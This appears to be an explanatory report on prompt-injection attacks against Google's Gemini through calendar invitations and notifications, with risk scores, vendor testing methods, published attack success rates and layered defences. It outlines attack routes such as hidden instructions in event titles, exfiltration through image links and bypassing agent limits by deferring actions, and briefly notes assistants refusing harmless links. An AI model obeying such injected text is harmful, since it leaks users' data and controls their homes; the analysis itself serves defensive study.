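| Disinformation | Long-term memory | Web app | Negligible | Low |
| Deleting or adding events | Tool misuse | Web app | Minor | Medium |
| Opening windows | Agent invocation | Phone app | Critical | Critical |
| Starting the boiler | Agent invocation | Phone app | Moderate | High |
| Switching lights | Agent invocation | Phone app | Moderate | High |
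| Downloading a file | App invocation | Phone app | Minor | Medium |
| Locating the user | App invocation | Google Assistant | Moderate | High |
| Live video | App invocation | Phone app and Google Assistant | Critical | Critical |
| Leaking meetings | App invocation | Phone app | Severe | Very high |
| Leaking emails | App invocation | Phone app | Critical | Critical |
| Worm | App invocation | Phone app | Critical | Critical |

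Four risks are critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14, or 71%, are high or worse, but Nassi and colleagues report 73%. They most likely counted live video twice, because their table has one column for it in the phone app and another for it in Google Assistant. That would give 11 of 15, or 73%. Nassi and colleagues also count 15 exploits in the abstract of a later conference talk.

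Two other entries in the table matter more because they may understate Gemini's risk. Downloading a file has a moderate safety rating but only a minor overall impact, although the highest-rated factor is supposed to determine it. If the safety rating is correct, the risk should be high, and the share of threats rated high or worse rises to 11 of 14, or 79%. The table rates the impact of disinformation as negligible, but the researchers describe its safety impact as minor, which would make its risk medium instead of low.

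The percentage also depends on how the researchers divided the consequences. They could reasonably have counted the boiler and the lights as one threat, since both involve the same agent and have the same ratings. The share would then be 9 of 13, or 69%. Either figure is a share of the threats they listed and doesn't measure how many users were in danger or how many attacks would succeed.

### What changed with the interface

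The table has nine entries for the phone app, four for Google Assistant and two for the web app. All ten threats rated high or worse appear on the phone app or Google Assistant, and none on the web app.

Part of this difference is real, because opening another app worked only on Android, where it relied on permissions that Android gives the assistant. This affects all six threats in the app invocation class, including three of the four critical ones. An iPhone user could still receive a malicious invitation, and Nassi and colleagues list the iPhone app among those open to injection, but the attack could not open Zoom in the same way. The assistant's tools also differed between clients, and control of the home was a feature of the phone app.

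The absence of serious threats on the web is weaker evidence. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated only one threat there, deleting and adding calendar events. Nothing they describe would prevent the web app from displaying a phishing link, which might even be easier to follow on a computer. Miggo Security's later calendar attack also showed that private meetings could be leaked without an Android app.

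Voice changes what the victim notices. On a screen, a user can stop reading an abusive message after a few words or see that a link looks odd. Google Assistant spoke the abuse aloud as part of an answer about the user's meetings, and anyone else in the room could hear it too. The impact scale does not distinguish between reading a message and hearing it.

The study's Google Assistant results also do not cover every voice device. The locating and video attacks opened a browser and Zoom, so those tests evidently took place on Android phones. Their results do not automatically apply to a smart speaker, which has no Zoom app to open and may have no camera. The ratings for an attack on someone's lights or boiler could still apply if the speaker can control them.

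Even the interface named in the table is sometimes uncertain. For spam, the table lists the phone app, but Nassi and colleagues describe a user asking Google Assistant about meetings. Someone speaking to a phone may not notice the difference, but it matters to a vendor trying to reproduce the attack.

Yair's later work for SafeBreach shows that attacks on Android can also arrive through notifications from messaging apps. He argues that people tend to have these read aloud when they are not holding the phone, such as while driving. He also argues that attacks needing several replies are easier because the voice assistant opens the microphone after asking a question. Because stored memory belongs to the account, an attack through a phone notification could also affect the assistant on the user's tablet, computer or smart speaker. A vendor that tests each device separately could miss this.

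Users have some control over that exposure because they can disconnect the Android feature that reads notifications or withdraw its permission, as Jungco (2026) explains in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. Two people with the same phone and the same version of Gemini may therefore face different risks.

### What a complete test grid would need

Thirteen of the 14 threats appear on only one interface, and the other, live video, appears on two of the three. For most threats, a reader cannot tell whether an empty cell in the grid means the attack failed, the interface lacked the necessary tool, or nobody tried the attack.

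A complete grid would cover 14 threats, three carriers and four platforms (the web app, the Android app, the iPhone app and Google Assistant), or 168 combinations. The published table fills 15 of them. Including smart speakers would increase the total. The testers could rule out many combinations without attempting an attack. For example, a browser tab cannot open an Android app. They should record the reason for each exclusion so that someone can recheck it when the vendor adds a tool.

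For a fair comparison, testers would also need to use the same text on each interface, with the same account settings and, where possible, the same model on the same day. If the wording differed between the phone and web tests, for example, that might explain a difference in results. Testers could then adapt the text to each interface, as a real attacker would, and report those results separately.

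Recording how far each attack got would also help. The hidden text might never reach the model, or the model might read it and ignore it. The model might follow it but lack the right tool, or call the tool and have the user cancel the action. Each of these outcomes protects the user on that occasion, but for a different reason. If an attack on the phone app failed only because the user noticed a warning, the same attack might work by voice.

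Every combination also needs repeated attempts in new conversations. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%, while 20 successes in 20 independent attempts would put the rate above about 83%. Testing all 168 combinations 20 times each would take 3,360 attempts, which is a lot of work for three researchers but manageable for a vendor that can automate the tests.

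### How far to trust the scores

The study gives its definitions and most of its reasoning, so readers can change a score they disagree with and recalculate the result. That is an advantage over a bare label such as "high severity". But the scores are still judgements, and some of the most serious ratings depend on debatable ones.

The researchers rated opening a window critical because someone outside could photograph the person at home. Burglary, the more obvious danger, has only a severe safety rating, which would make the overall risk very high. They rated leaking emails critical because emails can contain sensitive information, but the demonstration leaked only a subject line. That is closer to the meeting titles in the other leak, which they rated severe. A critical rating would fit an attack that could obtain full messages.

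The scale can also understate harm. Deleting a calendar event counts as minor because the user can reschedule it. That seems right for coffee with a friend, but much less so for a hospital appointment that the user misses as a result.

Taking the highest impact factor is cautious because it prevents three low ratings from hiding a serious one. But it ignores the other three ratings, so a threat rated severe on all four factors would rank below one rated critical for privacy alone.

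Averaging the likelihood factors has the opposite weakness, because easy conditions can offset a nearly impossible one. Suppose an attack needs secret knowledge of how the assistant is built but is otherwise as easy as possible. It scores 0 for knowledge and 3 on the other five factors, for a mean of 2.5. That counts as very likely under this method, even though hardly anyone could carry out the attack. This does not affect the Gemini results much, since the attacker needs only an email address, but it would matter to a vendor applying the method to other reports.

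The main result is fairly robust to small changes in likelihood. If every threat's likelihood score were one point lower, none would remain critical, but five would be very high and five high, so the total rated high or worse would still be ten of 14. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Gemini had a serious problem than that any particular threat was critical.

"Very likely" can also mislead, because the scores measure how easy an attack would be to attempt, not how often anyone attempts it. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quotes Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, as calling real-world prompt injection attacks "exceedingly rare". His statement is compatible with the researchers' rating, since an easy attack may be rare because few criminals have tried it yet. A vendor would be unwise to assume that will last.

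The scores also don't account for how many people own the equipment an attack needs. Opening the windows requires motorised windows connected to Google Home, which most users presumably lack, while almost everyone with a Google account has email. Both attacks receive the same likelihood because Nassi and colleagues assess the danger to a user who has the relevant equipment. To estimate the total harm, Google would need to know how many users have it.

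The most important missing number is the success rate. Nassi and colleagues recorded videos of their attacks and shared them with Google, which is good evidence that the attacks could work on a real product, but they do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of invitations reach the calendar and half of those victims ask the assistant about their events in time. The attack would succeed against 24% of targets if the model follows the hidden instruction 60% of the time, but only 2% if it does so 5% of the time, and both attacks would receive the same score of 2.5.

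## How vendors test an assistant before release and after a report

Attack success rate, which is missing from the Gemini study, is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If testers send an assistant 500 malicious emails and it leaks private data five times, the rate is 1%. Vendors can measure it before a release to see how exposed the assistant is, and again after a report to see whether their defences work. The rate depends on who attacks, how many tries they get and which defences are active, so it means little without those details.

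### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker can send many emails, so an attack that works only 1% of the time can still be likely to succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. That chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

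Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, ten tries would succeed 38% of the time and 100 tries 99% of the time. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, probably because some situations were much harder to attack than others, so extra tries helped in the easy ones and achieved little in the hard ones. The 63% happens to match the example above, but calculating backwards from it as if attempts were independent would give a rate of 1% per attempt, less than a quarter of the measured 4.7%.

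Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, contains a more extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen. It succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. The average does not describe any of the scenarios, because all 15 successes came in a single one, where the success rate was 7.5%.

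The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts. A vendor can cancel that advantage if it notices a run of suspicious invitations and blocks the sender. A useful test report therefore gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

### People who attack by hand

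A human red team attacks a product with the vendor's permission to find its weaknesses. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google's teams as specialists who work from realistic user profiles. A tester might create an account for an imaginary office manager, fill it with ordinary mail and hide an instruction in one message. The tester then asks the assistant something the office manager would ask, checks how far the assistant followed the hidden instruction, rewords the instruction and tries again. When an attack works, the team reports it to the engineers responsible for the product.

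Some vendors also pay for public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 entrants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each entrant saw the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, but controlled only one piece of outside content, such as the text of another email.

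To count as successful, an attack usually had to trigger the harmful action and also leave no sign of itself in the assistant's final reply, because many users read only that reply. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the assistant had taken the action, and a language model then scored how well the reply concealed the attack.

Entrants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They saw the assistant's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Measured against submissions, the success rate is 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is better for estimating how often an attack fails. Their rate is comparable with one from another test only if both count attempts in the same way.

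Entrants could see the victim's conversation, which a real attacker rarely could, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack. That limit may be too low, because a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a competition with more people like them might have produced higher rates.

### Programs that revise their own attacks

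An automated attacker is a program that repeats the same cycle of trying and rewording, often thousands of times. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps that most such programs share. The program proposes several texts, runs them against the assistant and scores the results, selects the most promising texts, and uses those to produce the next batch. A text might score low if the model merely mentions the hidden instruction and high if the model calls the tool the attacker wants.

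The programs differ mainly in how they produce the next batch. A search method has a language model rewrite the best texts so far. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to write better attacks. A gradient method calculates from the target model's internals which words to change. It needs access that outsiders rarely have, and it can take many queries. One well-known version uses 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens.

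An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence it faces. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran automated adaptive attacks against Gemini, using simulated users.

Automation lets a vendor test far more cases than a team could by hand, but it does not yet replace people. Nasr and colleagues gave a selection of scenarios to both the search program and human testers. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while the human testers succeeded in all of them. A vendor that relied on the program alone would have missed successful attacks in almost a third of these scenarios. The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 people, so it does not mean that a typical tester would beat the program.

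### Google's cycle of discovery and retraining

According to Gavish's account, which Google published in April 2026, the company collects new attacks from its human red teams, automated attackers, bug bounty, and public sources such as blogs and social media. It also holds live events where invited researchers attack features before release. Google puts all the attacks into one catalogue. Its security staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already have it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone.

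A catalogue entry starts as a single example, and a defence that blocks only that example is of little use. Google therefore uses a tool called Simula to generate variations, known as synthetic data. Variations on a calendar invitation attack might differ in wording, language or the action that the attacker wants. Gavish writes that the new workflow has "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%", but does not explain whether this refers to speed or volume. He gives no other measurements, including of how many attacks Google stops.

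Google then retrains its detectors, which are models that look for hostile instructions in incoming content. It divides the synthetic data into a training set and a validation set held back for testing, so a detector cannot score well just by memorising its training examples. But the variations in both sets come from the same catalogue, so a high validation score is good evidence that the detector recognises variants of known attacks and much weaker evidence that it would recognise a new technique.

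A detector that does well on its own can still fail in the finished product, for example if hostile text reaches the model by a route the detector does not cover. Google therefore runs end-to-end simulations, in which it attacks whole applications such as Gmail and Docs. It uses a standard set of test assets, so each run starts from the same content.

Google runs the simulation once with the new defence and once without it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed without a new detector and 50 succeed with it. If nothing else changed between the runs, the detector cut the success rate from 20% to 5%. Engineers also need to run ordinary requests through both versions, because a detector could stop every attack by blocking every email.

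This design is sound for deciding whether to keep a defence, because it isolates the defence's effect. It is less informative about the remaining danger, because the simulated attacks come from the same synthetic data that Google uses to improve its defences. Gavish reports that training has made Gemini better at ignoring injected instructions without making it less efficient at routine work, but he gives no success rates from before or after the training.

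### Why a fixed test set flatters a defence

A fixed test set is a collection of attacks that testers reuse without changing them. It takes few resources to run and gives repeatable results, so it is valuable for regression testing, which means checking after each update that old problems have not returned. However, it tends to underestimate how often real attacks would succeed. The attacks in it are usually older than the defence, so developers may have trained the assistant on them or on similar ones. Real attackers can also try something else when an attack fails, and a fixed set does not test for this.

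Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. They also held a competition for human attackers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

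Two of these defences add cues to the prompt to help the model tell the user's request from outside content. On a fixed benchmark, attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% on the benchmark to 96% with the search program. Another defence relied partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked. The program succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, so secrecy helped only a little.

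Shi and colleagues found the same pattern at Google, where defences for Gemini that looked good against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much it would cost a criminal to make it fail. They gave their attack programs ample computing power and, in some tests, a detector's confidence scores. Their high success rates therefore don't predict what will happen to users, and the detectors they defeated may still stop careless attackers. But the study shows that vendors cannot use a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks to support a claim that a product is secure. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the researchers who reached this finding.

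### Retesting after the Gemini report

Testing after a report is easier in one respect, because analysts can rerun a known attack using the finder's exact text and the same question on the same interface. If the attack now fails, they still need to find out whether the defence blocks the technique or only that wording. To do this, they can vary the text, the carrier, the user's question and the action the attacker wants, and run each version several times.

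Google says that after the Gemini report it reran prompts and scenarios based on the original research "along with numerous variations". It concludes that its defences are robust against the reported attacks. Nassi and colleagues print Google's full statement in an appendix.

The statement describes the variations as "numerous" but does not give their number, the success rates before and after the change, or the results for each interface, which limits what a reader can conclude. If Google tried 20 independent variations and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it tried 1,000 and all failed, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

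The strength of the test also depends on who wrote the variations. A program that only paraphrased the original text would provide a much weaker test than engineers who knew how the defences worked and tried to get around them. The missing results by interface are a particular problem for Gemini, because every threat that the researchers rated high or worse appeared on the phone app or Google Assistant, and a good result on the web app would be little evidence about those threats.

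Google has some reason to withhold a list of the techniques that still work, since it would help attackers. This does not explain why it also omitted the number of variations and a total for each interface, which would give an attacker almost nothing to use.

The researchers' paper does not fill the gap either. Nassi and colleagues give lower risk ratings for Gemini with defences in place, but they obtained these by rescoring the likelihood factors for a set of defences they recommend, not by attacking the product again.

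### What the four vendors have published

Anthropic has published more detailed figures than Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. The table shows its results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, with the model set to reason before it answers. Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker. The last test uses attacks from a later Gray Swan competition.

| Test | Sample | Attacker | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
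|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios | Shade, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios | Shade, tuned on the test cases | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 129 scenarios | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |
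| Gray Swan benchmark | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Competition entrants | Up to 15 | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% after 15 | Not tested |

Anthropic describes the first three tests as adaptive, but they are adaptive to different degrees. In the coding test, Shade learned to attack earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on Opus 5. An attacker that had learned on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

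The browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents it as a possible solution, but also includes OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but a true failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios is compatible with that result. The result also applies only to auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which checks both incoming content and outgoing actions. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always checks incoming content, but users can turn auto mode off. Anthropic did not include the setting that checks only incoming content in the browser test, so those users have no figure for their setup.

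OpenAI has published less. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site that compared the vendors' safety documents, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 by using known attacks in an internal evaluation of connectors, which link the model to outside services. Connectors are worth testing because they may link to someone's mail or calendar, but a fixed set of known attacks doesn't show how the model would respond to new ones.

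Anthropic also ran the Gray Swan benchmark on OpenAI's models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.5's successor, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its choice of benchmark deserves some caution. But the roughly tenfold gap appeared even though Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards and its rivals through their public services, which may include some.

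VentureBeat lists no published prompt injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. In the best recent comparison, a competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded most often against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering, but most of the models, including Opus 4.5, did not. Entrants could choose which model to attack, though they did not know the models' names.

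PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* names several of Microsoft's defences but gives no success rates for them. One is spotlighting, which isolates untrusted content in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, and spotlighting was one of two for which the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. They tested it on a research benchmark, not in Copilot, where Microsoft can combine it with other measures, so their figure does not measure the risk to Copilot's users.

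### Figures that look comparable, and the missing voice tests

Results for the same model can differ widely, even when the same company runs both tests. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. In the Gray Swan benchmark that The Decoder reports, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The competition figure counts every attempt by every entrant, including beginners' early failures, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could cite whichever suited its argument.

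Comparisons over time have a similar problem. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. Five months later, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8 in its coding test. The newer model may have been easier to attack, but it is at least as likely that the test was harder. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to trust because Anthropic reported results for both models on the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts.

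Rates after different numbers of attempts are not comparable either. A figure for 15 attempts will usually look worse than one for a single attempt, whichever model is safer. Results with safeguards should also not be compared with results without them, because the first describe a product and the second describe the model inside it. Google's 75% cannot be compared with any of these figures because it is not a success rate.

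None of the published results covers voice. Anthropic tested tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and OpenAI tested connectors. Gavish names Gmail and Docs as examples of the applications in Google's simulations. The competition included an assistant that controls a home, but through text. Google may have tested voice when it reran the Gemini researchers' scenarios, since several of the scenarios used Google Assistant, but Google does not mention voice in its statement.

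An assistant's resistance to attack in one interface is poor evidence of its resistance in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A test of a voice interface would also have to include human listeners. If a defence depends on the user refusing a suspicious action, testers need to know how often people notice such an action when the assistant reads it aloud, which an automated attacker cannot measure.

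## Layers of defence and the order in which they are rolled out

Layered mitigation means running several defences at once, at different points between the incoming content and the assistant's action. Staged mitigation means introducing defences one after another. A vendor can do one without the other. If it switched on five defences in a single night, they would be layered but not staged. If it used a crude filter for a month and then replaced it with a better one, the response would be staged, but only one defence would be in place at any time. After a serious report, vendors usually need both, because no single defence against prompt injection is complete and the better ones tend to take longest to build.

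### Seven defences against one invitation

Suppose an attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains a hidden instruction to gather the titles of the user's meetings and send them to a web address. The user asks the assistant for today's meetings, and the calendar returns three real events and the attacker's. Google described six defences for Gemini in June 2025, and Gavish added rules on tool use in his April 2026 account.

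A content classifier, one of the detectors that Google keeps retraining, checks the calendar's reply first. It can block the whole reply, remove the unsafe part so that Gemini answers from the rest, or let everything through. The best result here is a list of the three real meetings. A classifier stops attacks that resemble its training data before they reach the main model. It misses unfamiliar wording and any text that reaches the model by a route it does not cover.

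Classifiers can also block innocent content that looks hostile, such as an invitation to a security course whose title quotes an attack. Google's help page for Workspace users warns that Gemini will sometimes use only part of a user's content, or none of it. Losing a summary is a nuisance, but if a meeting is left out of the day's list, the user may miss it. False alarms can also outnumber real ones, because hostile invitations are rare. Suppose that one item in 10,000 is hostile, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million items, it would catch 90 attacks and flag about 1,000 innocent items, or about 11 false alarms for each attack caught. Google gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests on either page. The 99.9% it quotes for Gmail is the share of spam, phishing and malware blocked, which is weak evidence about prompt injection.

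If the title gets through, the software surrounds it with text reminding the model to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. Google calls this security thought reinforcement, and Microsoft's spotlighting works at the same point. Adding a reminder doesn't require retraining the model, and it may help with wording that the classifier missed. But the model reads the reminder in the same stream of text as the attack, and adaptive attacks usually defeated spotlighting in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The reminder can also hinder a user who wants the assistant to follow outside instructions, such as a meeting organiser's request.

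Google also trains the model itself on examples of injected text, so that it learns to continue with the user's request. This is called model hardening, and it applies wherever the model is used, including in interfaces that lack some other defence. It fails against attacks that differ enough from the examples. Meta SecAlign, a hardened model, failed when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. Hardening takes time and computing power. It could also make a model too cautious, so that it ignores instructions it should follow, though Gavish reports no loss of efficiency in routine work.

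If the model follows the instructions in the hidden title anyway, it still needs a tool that opens web addresses. A rule in ordinary software can block that tool from running after another tool has brought in outside content. Clever phrasing cannot get around such a rule, because the rule does not depend on wording. Attackers can still exploit gaps in these rules. Nassi and colleagues got around Gemini's limit on starting agents by telling the central model to wait for the user's next message and then act. Rules on tools also do not prevent harm that needs no second tool, such as the assistant reading abuse aloud.

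These rules inconvenience users most when they want several things done together. Nassi and colleagues recommend that the user confirm each tool an agent uses after the first in a single run. Someone who asked the assistant to find a free hour, delete an old meeting and book a new one would have to approve two of the three steps.

The attacker still has to get the stolen titles out of the account. One way is to have the assistant put them in a web address, so that loading the address sends them to the attacker. An image address works well because an app may load the image as soon as it displays the reply. Google's software therefore does not display external images when it cleans up the reply's markdown, the simple notation in which models write headings, links and pictures. It also checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's service for rating websites, and replaces unsafe ones with the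 words "suspicious link removed".

Cleaning links does not stop data that leaves by another route. In the attack that Miggo Security found, Gemini wrote the private meetings into a new calendar event, so there was no link to remove. A harmless-looking site may also pass, since SafeBreach found that an ordinary domain tends to be rated safe after a while. SafeBreach also describes Gemini refusing to open sites that Safe Browsing did not recognise, and apparently refusing even safe ones if the address had extra parameters. Many legitimate addresses have them, for instance to open a particular search or booking, so refusing them makes Gemini less useful.

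User confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the assistant carries it out. Specific messages make this effective, because someone who asked only to hear about today's meetings has good reason to reject a prompt to send them to an unknown site. The protection weakens once people approve by habit. A user who confirms 20 legitimate actions a day gives 7,300 approvals a year, and a single malicious request may look much like the rest. SafeBreach later bypassed confirmation by voice. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, which saves the user a tap but lets the action go ahead if nobody is watching.

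The last defence is a notice to the user. When Google's defences stop an attack, Gemini displays a warning with a link to a help page. The warning does not itself stop the attack, but it may make the user wary of the next invitation from the same sender. The user gets no warning of an attack that the other layers miss. Nassi and colleagues propose that the assistant report every action it has taken and offer to reverse it. This would reveal an undetected attack and let the user close a window the assistant had opened, but it could not retrieve a list of meetings already sent to a stranger.

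### When the failures multiply, and when they don't

Take three layers that miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks. If their failures are independent, so that getting past one layer does not change the odds at the next, the share that gets past all three is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Of 1,000 malicious invitations, 100 pass the first layer, 20 of those pass the second, and six pass the third. Layers are attractive mainly because three mediocre defences appear to make a good one.

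The multiplication is only correct if each later figure describes the attacks that have already beaten the earlier layers. For layers A, B and C, the exact formula is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

Suppose that 5% of the attacks are in a language that was rare in the training data of all three layers, and that every layer misses them as a result. To keep the overall miss rates at 10%, 20% and 30%, the layers must miss about 5.3%, 15.8% and 26.3% of the remaining attacks. If those misses are independent, roughly 0.2% of all attacks get through in addition to the 5% in the rare language. The total is 5.2%, almost nine times the 0.6% that would get through if all misses were independent, although each layer's overall miss rate is unchanged. In the worst case, the other two layers miss everything that the best layer misses,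 and the total is 10%.

Even the 10% figure holds only if the mix of attacks stays the same. An attacker who finds the shared weakness will use it every time, and nearly all of that attacker's invitations will succeed.

Three of Gemini's layers may share a weakness, because Google uses the same catalogue of known attacks to retrain its classifiers, refine its instructions to models and harden Gemini. A technique missing from the catalogue could defeat all three. Tool rules, link cleaning and user confirmations fail for other reasons, such as a forgotten case or an inattentive user. Adding one of these to a classifier probably protects more than adding a second classifier, even if the second classifier scores better when tested alone.

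The benefit of extra layers varied widely across Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. Of the attacks that beat the model, roughly a third also beat the added safeguards in the coding test, nearly half did in the computer-use test, and none did in the browser test. An estimate for computer use based on the browser result would therefore be badly wrong.

Anthropic and Google also assign the last check differently. In Claude Cowork's auto mode, software checks outgoing actions, while Gemini asks the user to approve risky ones. An automatic check requires fewer taps from the user and is not affected by fatigue, but it may share the model's blind spots, which differ from a person's.

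Errors on legitimate requests also accumulate across layers. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of these requests independently, together they block nearly 3%. Overlap helps here, because if all three block the same legitimate requests, the total is only 1%.

### What Google changed after the Gemini report

In the statement it gave Nassi and colleagues on 26 June 2025, Google lists three groups of defences that it "rolled out or improved".

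Google's defences fall into three groups. The first is broader user confirmation. Gemini now needs explicit approval for risky operations on Workspace data, between applications, or on devices, which covers the deleted meetings, the video call and the opened windows. The second combines better detection of suspicious links, sanitised web addresses and "Trust Level Policies", which Google does not explain. It mainly addresses phishing and data sent out through the browser. The third is injection detection, which includes a content classifier and improved defences against hostile instructions in the content a user supplies. Only detection could have helped against the false diagnosis that Google Assistant read aloud, since that attack involved no link and no action to confirm.

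The phrase "rolled out or improved" does not specify which defences were new. Nassi and colleagues write that the layers Google announced in June 2025 "were ineffective or weren't deployed" during their tests. If a defence was absent in February, adding it later was a real gain, and the study is no evidence against it. If it was present and failed, Google had to change it before it could count as a remedy. The researchers do not say which layers were absent and which failed, and outsiders cannot easily tell. Google's statement also describes the scenarios as theoretical, although the company had received videos of working attacks.

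Some outside evidence suggests that the changes were substantial. In its later research, SafeBreach retried the earlier technique of delaying an action until the user replied, and Gemini refused every time. Google had also added the Safe Browsing check since the first study. SafeBreach sells security products and went on to bypass these defences, so it had little reason to overstate their strength.

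Nassi and colleagues' own estimate of the remaining risk is weaker. They assume five defences are in place: isolation between agents, limits on chains of tools, simple checks on inputs and outputs, confirmation after outside data has come in, and a comparison of what the assistant does with and without that data. They then rescore the attack, which would now need a cluster of AI processors (1), specialist skill (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). The scores for opportunity (3) and user interaction (2) don't change. The mean score falls to 1.17, which makes the attack "unlikely". Six of the 14 risks become medium, four low and four very low.

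That mean is just under the limit of 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the attack to "moderately likely" and the six medium risks to high. An extra point for knowledge would be easy to justify, since secrecy gave one defence little protection against Nasr and colleagues' program. Isolation between agents, as the researchers define it, is also nearly the same as the arrangement they had found in Gemini and bypassed. Their ratings are better read as a target for a well-built set of defences than as an estimate of Gemini's risk after June 2025.

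### Quickest first, as far as anyone can tell

A vendor that has just reproduced the calendar attack can act within hours if it is willing to lose some functionality. It can stop the assistant from opening web addresses, either entirely or only after it has read the calendar. Gavish describes a central policy engine at Google that holds such rules as settings, so engineers can change them without retraining a model. The same system allows what he calls point fixes, such as blocking text that matches a given pattern. Such a pattern stops the reported wording and perhaps close variants, so it mainly gives the vendor time to develop a broader fix.

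Updating the detectors comes next, because retraining and testing them takes longer than changing a setting. Confirmations can come earlier or later. Gavish counts them among the defences that Google controls through settings, so requiring an existing confirmation for one more action may be quick. Designing a new one is slower, particularly if it has to make sense on a web page, a phone and by voice. Retraining the main model usually comes last, because it takes the most work and affects everything else the assistant does.

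Vendors have a reason to go beyond quick measures. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (Lidzborski, 2026) draws on three years of securing Gemini in Workspace. According to a summary of the conference talk, Lidzborski considers prompt filtering a cat-and-mouse game that defenders cannot win. He recommends structural measures instead: preparing low-risk input, hardening the context, controlling the sequence of steps with fixed rules, and cleaning the output. Yet Google credited an improved classifier with stopping the second set of attacks that SafeBreach reported. This is compatible with Lidzborski's advice if the classifier was the quick fix and structural changes were to follow, but Google has not described such a plan for that case.

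How far the ideal order matches what Google did is mostly a matter of inference. The dated facts are few.

| Date | Documented | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | Nassi and colleagues report the calendar attacks | Which defences were already running |
| 13 June 2025 | Google describes six defences and is still rolling out its classifiers | When the other five reached users |
| 26 June 2025 | Google lists confirmations, link handling and detection as deployed | The order, the dates and any temporary measures |
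| 17 August 2025 | SafeBreach reports attacks that get past the newer defences | Whether Google added a temporary rule |
| 14 November 2025 | Google confirms that better classifiers stop those attacks | When the better classifiers went into service |
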